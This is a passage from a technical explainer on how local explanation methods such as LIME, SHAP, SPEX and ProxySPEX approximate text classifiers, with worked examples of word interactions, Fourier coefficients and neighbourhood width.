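In a longer review, hiding "plot" might have little effect, because "director" and "screenplay" would still make the topic clear. The interaction would reappear only when a mask removed all of these clues. That will rarely happen with a method that removes one or two words at a time, and more often with one that removes half the words. So even for the same sentence, how simple the classifier looks depends partly on which variants a method uses.

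Turney's own solution was to score two-word phrases, so that the second word would supply some context. He rated each phrase by how much more often it occurred on web pages near "excellent" than near "poor". This wasn't always enough context. In a five-star review of *The Matrix*, the program gave "more evil" a strongly negative rating of −4.4, although the reviewer was praising a villain. The review's average rating was negative, so the program classified it as "not recommended".

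### Writing the score as a sum of interactions

"Unpredictable" has one interaction, but a sentence can have a great many, and it helps to have a way of listing them all. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, presents the standard one, called the Fourier expansion. Write xᵢ = +1 if the variant keeps word i and xᵢ = −1 if it changes the word. Then

f(x) = Σ c_S × (product of xᵢ over the words i in S)

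where the sum runs over every possible group S of words, including the empty group. Each coefficient c_S measures the strength of one interaction, and the number of words in S is its order. The coefficient of the empty group is the average score. For two words, the formula is

f = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂

Every function of the masks has exactly one expansion of this kind. Each coefficient is the average, over all masks, of the score times the matching product of +1s and −1s.

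The review "Her acting never fails to impress" is again the example, this time with (invented) probabilities of a positive label instead of logits. Only "never" and "fails" vary.

| Variant | "never" | "fails" | Score | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | kept | kept | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| Her acting fails to impress | removed | kept | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Her acting never to impress | kept | removed | 0.3 | 0.575 |
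| Her acting to impress | removed | removed | 0.6 | 0.325 |

The average score is 0.475. For "never", the coefficient is (0.9 − 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.6)/4 = 0.125, and for "fails" it is (0.9 + 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.6)/4 = 0.025. For the pair, it is (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.6)/4 = 0.275. So

f = 0.475 + 0.125 × never + 0.025 × fails + 0.275 × never × fails

The pair has by far the largest effect. O'Donnell shows that the variance of the scores equals the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the average. The best weighted sum keeps the two single-word terms and loses the pair, so its fidelity is

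R² = (0.125² + 0.025²) ÷ (0.125² + 0.025² + 0.275²) ≈ 0.18

A list of word weights leaves about 82% of the variation unexplained and is wrong by 0.275 on every row of the table.

The example also shows why two reasonable methods can disagree about the same word. Removing only "never" lowers the score by 0.8, and removing only "fails" lowers it by 0.6. These leave-one-out weights add up to 1.4, but removing both words lowers the score by only 0.3. A word's average effect, which is twice its coefficient, is much smaller, at 0.25 for "never" and 0.05 for "fails". The average also includes the variants where the other word is missing, in which the effect is reversed. For example, when "fails" is missing, keeping "never" lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3, so the average effect of "never" is the mean of +0.8 and −0.3, which is 0.25.

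Holding a word fixed works here just as it did with the topic of the review. If every variant keeps "fails", its x is always +1, and the formula becomes

f = (0.475 + 0.025) + (0.125 + 0.275) × never = 0.5 + 0.4 × never

This matches both remaining scores, 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier still contains the interaction, but the interaction's coefficient has merged with the coefficient of "never", which is why the leave-one-out weight (twice 0.4) is so large.

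*A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions on the Biased Hypercube* (2025) gives the general rule for how coefficients change when some inputs are fixed. The new coefficient of a group of unfixed words is the sum of the old coefficients of every group made of those words plus any number of the fixed ones, including none. Each old coefficient takes a plus or minus sign that depends on the fixed values. Terms can merge or cancel, but their number never increases. With 20 words there are up to 2²⁰ terms, and fixing 15 of the words leaves at most 2⁵ = 32.

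Measured by the number of terms in such a formula, a classifier is never harder to describe on the smaller set of texts than on the larger one. Given a formula for the larger set, we can fill in the words that stay the same and get a local formula with no more terms. However, the classifier may be just as hard to describe locally, and even a shorter formula may still be too long to be useful.

The amount of interaction also depends on whether the score is a probability or a logit. Suppose that a review has even odds of being positive and that two words of praise each add 3 to the logit. The logit goes from 0 to 3 to 6, with no interaction. The probability goes from 0.5 to 0.95 to 0.998, so the second word seems to add almost nothing after the first. Converting the four probabilities for "never fails" to logits removes little of the interaction, raising the R² of the best weighted sum only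 from 0.18 to 0.24.

### How simple are real classifiers near one text?

The eli5 tutorial examines a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages by topic. The classifier compresses each text into 100 numbers and then applies a nonlinear model, so its weights don't help a reader understand its decisions. It labeled one message, about kidney stones, as medical. On variants of that message, a tiny decision tree that looked only for the words "kidney" and "pain" agreed with the classifier about 98% of the time, counting variants close to the original more heavily.

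This result is weak evidence of simplicity because most of the variants were easy. The classifier's average probability for the medical category was about 92% across them, so a tree that always answered "medicine" would probably have scored over 90%. A better test would use more than one message and a measure such as R², which is zero for a model that always guesses the average.

Kang and colleagues ran such a test in their study of SPEX. They sorted 160 film reviews by length into eight groups of 20. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned for sentiment. They replaced words with an "unknown word" token and recorded the logit of the positive class.

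Testing every interaction is out of the question for long reviews, so SPEX bets that only a few have large coefficients. It finds them as follows:

1. It chooses masks in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into groups, so that the scores reveal the total for each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups will contain just one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the queries with certain words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. This flips the sign of a term if the term contains an odd number of the switched words.
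3. It works out from the pattern of signs which words the large term contains. The switches follow an error-correcting code, like those that recover messages from a noisy radio signal, so a few misleading signs needn't spoil the result.
4. It subtracts the term and looks for others, until it can't find any more.

The table compares SPEX with two simpler fits. One is a weighted sum of words, and the other adds a term for every pair of words. (Fitting all the pairs was too slow for the longer reviews.)

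| Words in the review | R², words only | R², words and pairs | R², SPEX | Average terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 209 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | – | 0.87 | 118 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| 512–1,023 | 0.61 | – | 0.73 | 86 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |

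In the column for words alone, a typical short review has an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.18 for "Never fails." Most of the classifier's behavior near such a review is therefore close to adding up words, which supports the use of local explanations. Pairs of words account for most of the rest. LIME's weights did about as well as the plain weighted sum in every group.

SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence that the classifier is simple around them. Its formulas for these reviews used 37% of all possible terms on average, and a formula with that many terms can fit a complicated function as well as a simple one. SPEX also used about 16,000 queries for a review of 8 to 11 words, which has at most 2,048 masks. That is enough queries to try every mask and calculate the coefficients exactly.

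The long reviews are a better test of the assumption that a few large coefficients are enough to describe the function. In these reviews, which have more than a thousand words and an enormous number of possible interactions, only about 82 terms explained 71% of the variance. The last column doesn't show that longer reviews have simpler functions, though, because R² falls as well. The unexplained 29% might consist of thousands of small interactions, or of larger ones that SPEX failed to find.

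Sentiment is also an easy case for a weighted sum of words. Kang and colleagues ran the same comparison on two question-answering datasets with a Llama 3.2 model, where the score measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer. On DROP, which requires counting, sorting or arithmetic, a weighted sum of words had an R² of 0.29 for passages of 32 to 63 words, compared with 0.58 for SPEX. On HotpotQA, where the answer may depend on up to three sentences together, they masked whole sentences. For passages of 8 to 15 sentences, a weighted sum of sentences had an R² of 0.38, adding pairs of sentences raised this to 0.63, and SPEX reached 0.87.

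These models generate text, so the results don't apply directly to classifiers, but they suggest that how simple a model is near one text depends heavily on the task. A reviewer who likes a film tends to say so several times, and each "wonderful" is evidence of a positive review on its own. In question answering, a sentence that gives a man's birthplace is useless unless another sentence says who he is.

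### Large interactions built from smaller ones

SPEX needs tens of thousands of queries for a long text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by relying on another regularity. When a group of three words has a large coefficient, some of the pairs and single words inside it usually do too. Butler and colleagues call such interactions hierarchical.

To measure this, they took the k largest coefficients and, for each one's group of words, calculated what fraction of the groups made by removing one word were also on the list. The average of these fractions is the direct subset rate. For example, the three largest coefficients for "never fails" belong to the empty group (0.475), the pair (0.275) and "never" (0.125). The empty group counts as 1 by definition. "Never" also counts as 1, because removing its only word leaves the empty group, which is on the list.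 The pair counts as ½, because "never" is on the list but "fails" isn't. The rate is 2.5/3, or about 83%.

Butler and colleagues calculated the rate for 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, after running SPEX until its R² passed 0.9. It was above 80% for every list length they tried. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since single words score 100% automatically, and even "never fails", with its dominant pair, reaches 83%. A second measure, the share of interactions that can be built one word at a time with every step also on the list, is more convincing. It was nearly 100%. Under the strictest measure, which requires every smaller group inside an interaction to be on the list, the rate was lower and fell as the lists grew longer.

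ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy by way of decision trees:

1. It masks words at random and queries the model.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees added together, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. It converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, which is possible without any further queries.
4. It keeps the largest coefficients and, if this improves the fit, estimates them again from the original scores.

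A tree splits on one word and then another, so it suits hierarchical interactions well. It finds the pair "never fails" most easily if one of the two words has some effect alone.

The sentiment test used DistilBERT again, on 20 IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set of trees. That is fewer than the number of words in any of the reviews, and even a 256-word review has 32,640 pairs of words and about 2.8 million groups of three. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same fidelity, but it was only about three times as fast on this small classifier because fitting the trees also takes time.

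Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a method that fits a weighted sum and sets the less useful weights to zero. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX had about 15% to 25% higher fidelity on average. As the number of queries grew, LASSO stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This difference matters more than the size of the gap because more queries would have helped LASSO if it had only been short of data. Most of its remaining error must therefore come from interactions that no list of word weights can represent.

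The trees can also miss interactions. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten interactions, each among five randomly chosen inputs, with no smaller interactions within them. The function is very simple if measured by its number of terms, but the boosted trees fitted it badly. The success of ProxySPEX on real text is therefore some evidence that the important interactions there are hierarchical, but the trees may have missed others.

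Shortening the formula adds a smaller error. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), ProxySPEX keeps the fewest coefficients that account for 95% of the total squared weight in the trees. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the classifier's behaviour the formula captures. If the trees explain 80% of the classifier's variance, a shortened formula that follows them closely will explain about 80% at best, unless the final re-estimation improves it.

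Both studies show that the function around one text is often compressible, but neither fitted the same kind of formula to a classifier's behaviour on all texts. The comparison with the whole classifier therefore depends on the reasoning about fixed context and on the trouble other researchers have had with global surrogates. A formula with 200 terms is still too long for most readers, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than word weights. A list of ten words with a weight for each loses some fidelity, even around a single review.

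### Nothing guarantees simplicity

These results are averages over particular models and datasets. In principle, the function around a sentence can be anything. For any list of 1,048,576 labels, one for each mask of a 20-word sentence, there is a possible classifier that returns exactly those labels, such as a lookup table. With two labels, there are 2^1,048,576 such lists but only about 2^1,000 descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer, so hardly any of the possible functions have a short description in any description language. Butler and colleagues make the related point that learning the function is exponentially hard without some assumption about its coefficients.

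A function can also be easy to describe but impossible to approximate with a list of word weights. Suppose a sentence has three negating words, and a classifier reverses its verdict each time one of them is removed. Its expansion has a single term, the product x₁x₂x₃. Each word's average effect is zero, and the best weighted sum has an R² of zero. O'Donnell calls functions like this parity functions, because they depend only on whether the number of missing words is odd or even. Fixing one word doesn't help much, since it leaves a parity function of the other two. The merging that worked for "unpredictable" makes this formula additive only once all but one of the negations are fixed.

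Real classifiers seem not to compute functions like these, at least when there are many inputs. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) cites earlier work showing that transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT, have difficulty learning parity even though they can represent it. In its own measurements on 256-token sequences, only about 5 to 10 tokens had a large influence on the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa or Gemma. It also estimates that interactions of order 15 or higher carried at most about 2% of the total weight in these models and BERT.

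These numbers still allow considerable complexity, since an interaction among 14 tokens is not simple. Haris and colleagues also added continuous random noise to the inputs instead of masking words, so the results may differ for the variants that local explanations use. The most influential tokens were consistently the first and the last, which suggests that part of the concentration is related to position rather than meaning.

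Sizeable interactions do remain in practice. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. There is no reason to pull the lever, and doing so might strain a muscle. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. SHAP's word weights attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, where those words appear together and pulling the lever saves five lives.

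## How does a linear fit turn variants into word weights?

SPEX can show that four words act together, but most local explanations give one number per word. LIME gets these numbers by fitting a linear regression to the classifier's scores for a few thousand variants. For some simple classifiers, we can work out the weights by hand, and they aren't always what a reader would expect.

### From variants to weights

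With its default settings, the LIME software package treats a text as follows:

1. It lists the distinct words in the reference sentence. Call their number d.
2. For each variant, it draws a whole number from 1 to d, all equally likely, and picks that many distinct words at random.
3. It removes every occurrence of those words and records the mask.
4. It queries the classifier for the probability of the class in question.
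5. It gives the variant a closeness, which is near 1 if the variant lost few words and near 0 if it lost almost all of them.
6. It fits a weighted sum of words to the probabilities, using ridge regression.
7. It shows the words with the largest weights, positive or negative, up to a limit of 10.

The default is 5,000 variants, including the original sentence. With this many variants, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

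The regression in step 6 chooses the starting value w₀ and the word weights w₁ to w_d that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = Σ πₖ × (f(xₖ) − g(mₖ))² + λ × (w₁² + … + w_d²)

Here xₖ is the k-th variant, mₖ is its mask, πₖ is its closeness, f is the classifier and g is the surrogate. The first part of the loss measures how badly the surrogate matches the classifier, with close variants counting for more. The second part, the ridge penalty, pulls the word weights towards zero, with λ = 1 by default. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that this penalty hardly matters for a text with a few dozen distinct words, because the first part sums 5,000 terms.

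The closeness for text comes from the cosine distance between the variant's mask and a mask of all 1s:

π = exp(−D² ÷ 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(share of distinct words kept)

The width ν is 0.25 by default. (The package calls it 25, because the code multiplies distances by 100.)

The weights are changes in probability. In an example from *LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the method, a classifier gives a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the header words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports that the classifier's new probability was close to that.

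Step 3 removes all occurrences of a word together, so if a review says "not bad" in one place and "not funny" in another, both uses of "not" share one weight. The package has a setting, off by default, that treats each position separately and replaces each removed word with a placeholder. Its documentation recommends this setting for classifiers that use word order, which include nearly every neural network that processes text.

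Step 2 makes every number of removals equally likely. For a sentence with 20 distinct words, about 250 of the 5,000 variants therefore lose exactly one word, or only about a dozen for each word. About 250 more lose all 20 words and are empty. Words also tend to be kept or removed together. A variant that kept one word probably lost fewer words than average, so in a long text it also keeps any other given word about two-thirds of the time. If LIME flipped a coin for each word instead, whether a variant kept one word would not affect its chance of keeping another.

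### Where the weights settle

Because the variants are random, two runs on the same sentence give slightly different weights. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its modified versions, lists this instability among the method's five main problems.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of variants grows, the weights vary less and approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the reference sentence and LIME's settings. Averages over random samples usually converge, so the more useful result is their formula for these values, which lets us take a classifier whose workings we know and check whether LIME would describe it correctly.

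It follows from the formula that if a classifier's score is the sum of two simpler scores, its word weights are the sums of the weights for each. Similarly, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its LIME weights are the averages of the weights for the individual trees. This applies only to the quantity LIME fits. If a classifier adds several scores and then converts the total to a probability with a nonlinear function, the weights for the probability are not the sums of the weights for the individual scores.

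The formula is complicated in general, but it becomes much simpler for a long text if every variant counts equally, however many words it has lost. In this wide-neighbourhood limit, the weight of word j is approximately

wⱼ ≈ 3 × (mean score of variants that keep word j − typical mean)

where the typical mean is the same quantity averaged over all the words in the text. The subtraction is necessary because words tend to stay together. Variants that keep "the" are longer than average, so they are more likely to contain whatever the classifier is looking for, and "the" shouldn't get credit for that.

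### Three classifiers with known answers

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "food" and 0 otherwise. The mean score is 1 among the variants that keep "food" and about 2/3 among those that keep some other word, because "food" stays in about 2/3 of them. The weight of "food" is 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the weight of any other word is 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0.

That is the right answer, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that it holds exactly for any width, not just in the limit. But this is an easy test, because the regression fits a weighted sum of words and the classifier already is one, with a weight of 1 for "food" and 0 for the rest. The same goes for any classifier that adds up a fixed amount for each word present.

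Their next example isn't a weighted sum. The classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the score is

f = food + about × everything − food × about × everything

They ran LIME on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, including these three. The table's values are calculated from the wide-neighbourhood formula with the approximations for a long review.

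| Word kept | Mean score | Mean score minus typical mean | Word weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1.000 | 0.233 | 0.70 |
| about | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| everything | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| any other word | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

With the default width, the full formula gives about 0.56 for "food" and still about 0.20 for each of the others. Mardaoui and Garreau ran the default version of LIME 100 times on this review, and the weights clustered around the predicted values.

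They consider this result satisfying, and in one respect it is, because LIME picks out the three words that matter and ranks "food" first without access to the rule. Leave-one-out would have given all three words a weight of zero. If we remove "food", the other two words keep the score at 1, and if we remove "about" or "everything", "food" keeps it there. LIME avoids this problem because most of its variants are missing several words at once.

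But nobody could recover the rule from the weights. A reader who saw 0.56, 0.20 and 0.20 would probably conclude that "about" adds to the score by itself, but it adds nothing without "everything". They might also expect removing "food" to cut the score by more than half, when the score wouldn't change.

The third example is closer to a real classifier. TF-IDF is a common way of turning a text into numbers. It gives a word a high value if the word is frequent in the text and rare in other texts. The version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse also rescales the values so that their squares add up to 1. A linear TF-IDF classifier multiplies each word's value by a coefficient and adds up the results. In the wide-neighbourhood limit, they find that the weight of a word is about

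1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value in the full text

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the score of the full review, but its LIME weight is about 0.82. The weight is larger because removing other words rescales the remaining TF-IDF values upward, so the same word contributes more than 0.6 to a short variant. LIME averages over these short variants, so its weight overstates the word's contribution to the full review. Every word's weight is inflated by the same factor, so the ranking is still correct.

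The factor of 1.36 is approximate. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate it by replacing the average of a curved function with the function of the average, which they acknowledge gives too low a number. Without this approximation, the factor is about 1.6 in the wide-neighbourhood limit and about 1.3 with the default width. This probably explains why 1.36 matched their default runs so well, which surprised them. They also drew the coefficients at random, half of them negative on average, so the effects of each word on the other words' values mostly cancelled. If all the words had the same positive coefficient and the same TF-IDF value, these effects would add up, and the factor in the wide-neighbourhood limit would be only about 0.8.

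### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem describes what happens with "enough" variants, so it is reassuring only if 5,000 is enough. Mardaoui and Garreau give a number of variants that is guaranteed to suffice, but it grows with the ninth power of d and becomes enormous when the width is small. For 35 distinct words and the default width, it is more than 10⁹³. Such a text has only 2³⁵ masks, or about 34 billion, so trying them all would take far less computation.

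The true requirement is almost certainly far lower, and Mardaoui and Garreau say they don't think the bound is tight. Their predictions were no less accurate for a review with 52 distinct words than for one with 29. The support for using 5,000 variants therefore comes from experiments like their 100 runs, which used small decision trees and linear models on Yelp reviews. When they tried 50 variants on a review with 29 distinct words, the weights varied wildly from run to run. That is a reason to check the settings of other implementations, since Captum, a library of explanation methods, draws 50 variants by default in its version of LIME.

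The analysis also assumes that the classifier receives TF-IDF values, which don't encode word order. The worked examples don't apply to a neural network that processes words in order, but the proof that the weights settle should still hold because it relies mainly on the scores being bounded.

A word the classifier ignores can still get a nonzero weight. Mardaoui and Garreau couldn't prove that such words get a weight of exactly zero for text, and their formula shows that this isn't true. In the "food" example, each of the 32 irrelevant words gets about 0.0007 in the wide-neighbourhood limit, even with unlimited variants. This is too small to mislead anyone, but a small weight doesn't prove that the classifier uses the word.

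A more serious omission is how the package selects which words to show. Mardaoui and Garreau give every word a weight, while the package normally chooses up to 10 words and then fits the regression again with only those. When showing six words or fewer, it chooses them by adding words to the regression one at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues' original version used LASSO. The second fit changes the weights because the hidden words still affect the scores and tend to be present when the shown words are. In the wide-neighbourhood limit, each of 10 shown words gains about a twelfth of every hidden word's weight. If a review has 25 hidden words with a weight of 0.02 each, every shown word gains about 0.04. The weights for two classifiers also no longer add up to the weights for their sum, since the package may select different words for each.

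### Shapley values

LIME's closeness formula and penalty are somewhat arbitrary. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which instead derives the weights from a list of desirable properties. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the words as the players and the score as the payoff.

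A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added to the text, taken over every possible order of adding the words. Each order starts with the empty text and adds the words one at a time, each in its original position.

Take the two-word review "not bad", with these (invented) logits:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| not bad | +1.5 |
| bad | −2.5 |
| not | −0.5 |
| (empty) | 0 |

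Adding "not" first changes the score by −0.5, and then adding "bad" changes it by +2. In the reverse order, "bad" changes the score by −2.5 and "not" then changes it by +4. The Shapley value of "not" is (−0.5 + 4)/2 = 1.75, and that of "bad" is (2 − 2.5)/2 = −0.25. They add up to 1.5, the difference between the scores of the full review and the empty text.

With d words there are too many orders to list, but many of them involve the same comparison. The general formula groups these together:

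φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of words that doesn't include word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the score of the variant that keeps only those words. The factor in the first brackets is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only word weights with all three of these properties:

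- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the word weights add up to the classifier's score for the reference sentence.
- **Missingness:** a word that isn't in the reference sentence gets a weight of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the classifier changes so that a word's effect on the score goes up or stays the same in every variant, the word's weight doesn't go down.

*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies local accuracy as a property that separates SHAP from the original LIME. For the "food" rule, LIME's surrogate in the wide-neighbourhood limit gives the full 35-word review a score of about 1.15, although the classifier gives it exactly 1. The Shapley values are 2/3 for "food" and 1/6 each for "about" and "everything", which add up to the classifier's score of 1.

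### The same regression with different weights

Despite the different starting point, SHAP turns out to be closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if we drop the penalty and replace the closeness of a variant that keeps k of the d words with

π = (d − 1) ÷ (number of masks that keep k words × k × (d − k))

This closeness is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the surrogate to match both exactly. For a 20-word sentence, variants that keep 19 words or just one have a closeness of 0.05, while a variant that keeps 10 words has a closeness of about one millionth. Together, the 184,756 variants that keep 10 words count about a fifth as much as the 20 variants that lack one word.

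So "closeness" is no longer a good name for π, since a variant with only one word left counts as much as a nearly complete sentence, whereas LIME's default gives nearly empty variants almost no influence.

Suppose that "not bad" occurs in a long review whose other words have no effect on the score. Removing either or both of the two words changes the score as in the table above. "Bad" raises the score by 2 when "not" is present and lowers it by 2.5 when "not" is absent. The methods below all average these two effects but weight them differently.

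| Method | Share given to the effect with the other word present | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100% | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| LIME, default width | about 63% | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| LIME, wide neighbourhood | 50% | +1.75 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value | 50% | +1.75 | −0.25 |

Default LIME gives "bad" a positive weight and SHAP gives it a negative one, although both use the same classifier, masks and scores. Neither weight is wrong, but the positive one is more helpful to a reader who wants to know what "bad" does in this review, because the review contains "not". The Shapley value gives equal weight to the case where "not" is absent.

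The last two rows agree only because the interaction involves two words. In a long review, Shapley values give equal weight to a word's effect with 10%, 50% or 90% of the other words present. Wide-neighbourhood LIME gives most weight to its effect with about half of them present, because a regression estimates a word's effect by comparing variants with and without it, and there are few such comparisons when nearly all or nearly none of the words are present. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when five particular words are all present. Each has a Shapley value of 0.2, so together they account for the whole score. Wide-neighbourhood LIME gives each about 0.14, or 0.71 in total.

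The uniqueness proof makes Shapley values sound more authoritative than they are. It shows that they are the only weights with all three properties, but local accuracy is a questionable requirement when the words interact. That property guarantees that the weights add up to the right total for the full sentence, but not for the other texts. With a starting value of 0, the weights for "not bad" predict a score of −0.25 for "bad" alone, when the classifier's score is −2.5.

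The values are also unique only for a given way of removing words, and the proof doesn't establish whether to use deletion or infilling. Lundberg and Lee's own definition averages the classifier's output over inputs that share the kept words, which is closer to filling the gaps than to leaving them empty. In practice, they simplify this by assuming that the features are independent, which is rarely true of words in a sentence.

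## How wide is the neighbourhood, and does a good fit prove the explanation right?

Default LIME and the Shapley value give "bad" opposite signs in "not bad" only because they weight the same variants differently. Two LIME explanations of the same prediction can also conflict, because the user can change the width of the neighbourhood, ν, which many papers call the bandwidth or the kernel width.

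Since LIME is equally likely to remove any number of words, the average variant lacks about half of the distinct words in the reference sentence, which is further away than "local" suggests. The closeness formula gives such variants less influence. For a variant missing a share t of the distinct words, it works out as

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² ÷ 2ν²)

At the default width of 0.25, 2ν² is 0.125. If half the words are removed, √(1 − t) is about 0.707, so the closeness is exp(−0.293² ÷ 0.125), or about 0.50. The closeness is about 0.98 with a tenth of the words removed and 0.02 with nine tenths removed. So a review missing half its words still counts about half as much as a nearly intact one.

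The table compares the default neighbourhood with a narrower and a wider one, for a review with 35 distinct words. The last column is the weight LIME would give "bad", using the earlier invented scores for "not bad".

| Width ν | Closeness, 10% gone | Closeness, 50% gone | Closeness, 90% gone | Average share missing, after weighting | Weight of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 15% | +1.2 |
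| 0.25 (default) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 30% | +0.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 49% | −0.2 |

The classifier and its scores are the same in every row. In a narrow neighbourhood, most of the variants that carry much weight still contain "not", so "bad" raises the review's score. In a wide one, "not" is often missing and "bad" lowers the score. The effect of "bad" changes sign at a width between 0.4 and 0.5.

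In one experiment, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the sign changes not far below the default width. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

*BayLIME* (2020) says the best available strategy is to try different widths and see whether the explanations make sense, but concedes that this is open to bias. A user who expects "came" to be negative, for example, can find a width that gives that result. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still reports no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice as under continuing discussion.

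### What a narrower neighbourhood costs

A narrower neighbourhood fixes more of the context, which can remove interactions, but it can also make the explanation less stable. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, tested neighbourhood widths on a wavy curve with a single input variable. As the neighbourhood widened, the R² of the straight-line fit fell, but repeated runs gave more consistent slopes. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, but its slope is hard to estimate from points that lie close together.

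Their method picks the widest neighbourhood that still reaches a chosen R², such as 0.9. For a model that predicts the risk of death from medical data, the best width differed between the two people they examined, so one default may not suit every text. An R² of 0.9 may also be hard to reach for text. In the SPEX tests, a weighted sum of words averaged below 0.9 even for the shortest film reviews.

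At very small widths, the fit can collapse instead of improving. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, call this the paradox of small bandwidth. When they used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions about wines, a width of 0.1 gave every feature a weight of zero. The original example had almost all of the total closeness, so the regression had nothing to learn from.

Visani and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the ridge penalty. If every variant has a tiny closeness, errors in the fit add almost nothing to the total that the regression minimises, while nonzero weights add as much as before, so the regression shrinks the weights towards zero. They argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because the penalty is meant to cope with noisy data and the classifier's outputs contain no noise.

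The same thing can happen with text. For a sentence with 20 distinct words, at a width of 0.005, a variant that lacks one word has a closeness of about 0.000003. With the default penalty and 5,000 variants, a word whose removal lowers the probability by 0.8 would get a weight of about 0.00003. Without the penalty, its weight would be 0.8, the same as in leave-one-out.

Gaudel and colleagues avoid the collapse by sampling points very close to the original, for example by slightly fading part of an image. They note that this is impossible for text, which isn't continuous. A variant can't lose a tenth of a word, so the narrowest useful neighbourhood is the reference sentence and the variants missing one word.

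A weighted sum fits that neighbourhood perfectly, however complicated the classifier is. A sentence with 20 words gives 21 texts, and the surrogate has 21 free numbers, so it has one for each text. In the earlier example with probabilities, "Her acting never fails to impress" scored 0.9, removing "never" gave 0.1 and removing "fails" gave 0.3. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 reproduce all three scores, so R² is 1. But the same weights predict a probability of −0.5 when both words are missing, while the classifier gave 0.6.

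Widening the neighbourhood to include that variant restores the interaction and lowers R² to about 0.18. The lower figure is more informative because it comes from a test the surrogate could fail.

### High scores and a missed mechanism

The eli5 tutorial demonstrates this problem on several classifiers whose workings are known. Its TextExplainer fits a logistic regression to words and pairs of adjacent words, then tests it on variants that it didn't use for the fit. It reports two numbers. Weighted accuracy is label agreement, with variants closer to the original counting for more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares their probabilities:

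KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the classifier's probability for a class, q is the surrogate's, and the sum runs over the classes. The divergence is zero when the two match exactly. With two classes, if the classifier gives one of them a probability of 0.9, a surrogate that gives it 0.8 has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that gives it 0.5 has about 0.37.

All the demonstrations use the newsgroup message about kidney stones.

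| Classifier | Variants and surrogate | Weighted accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel classifier | Words removed | 0.986 | 0.020 |
| Odd length or "medication" | Words removed | 0.79 | 0.33 |
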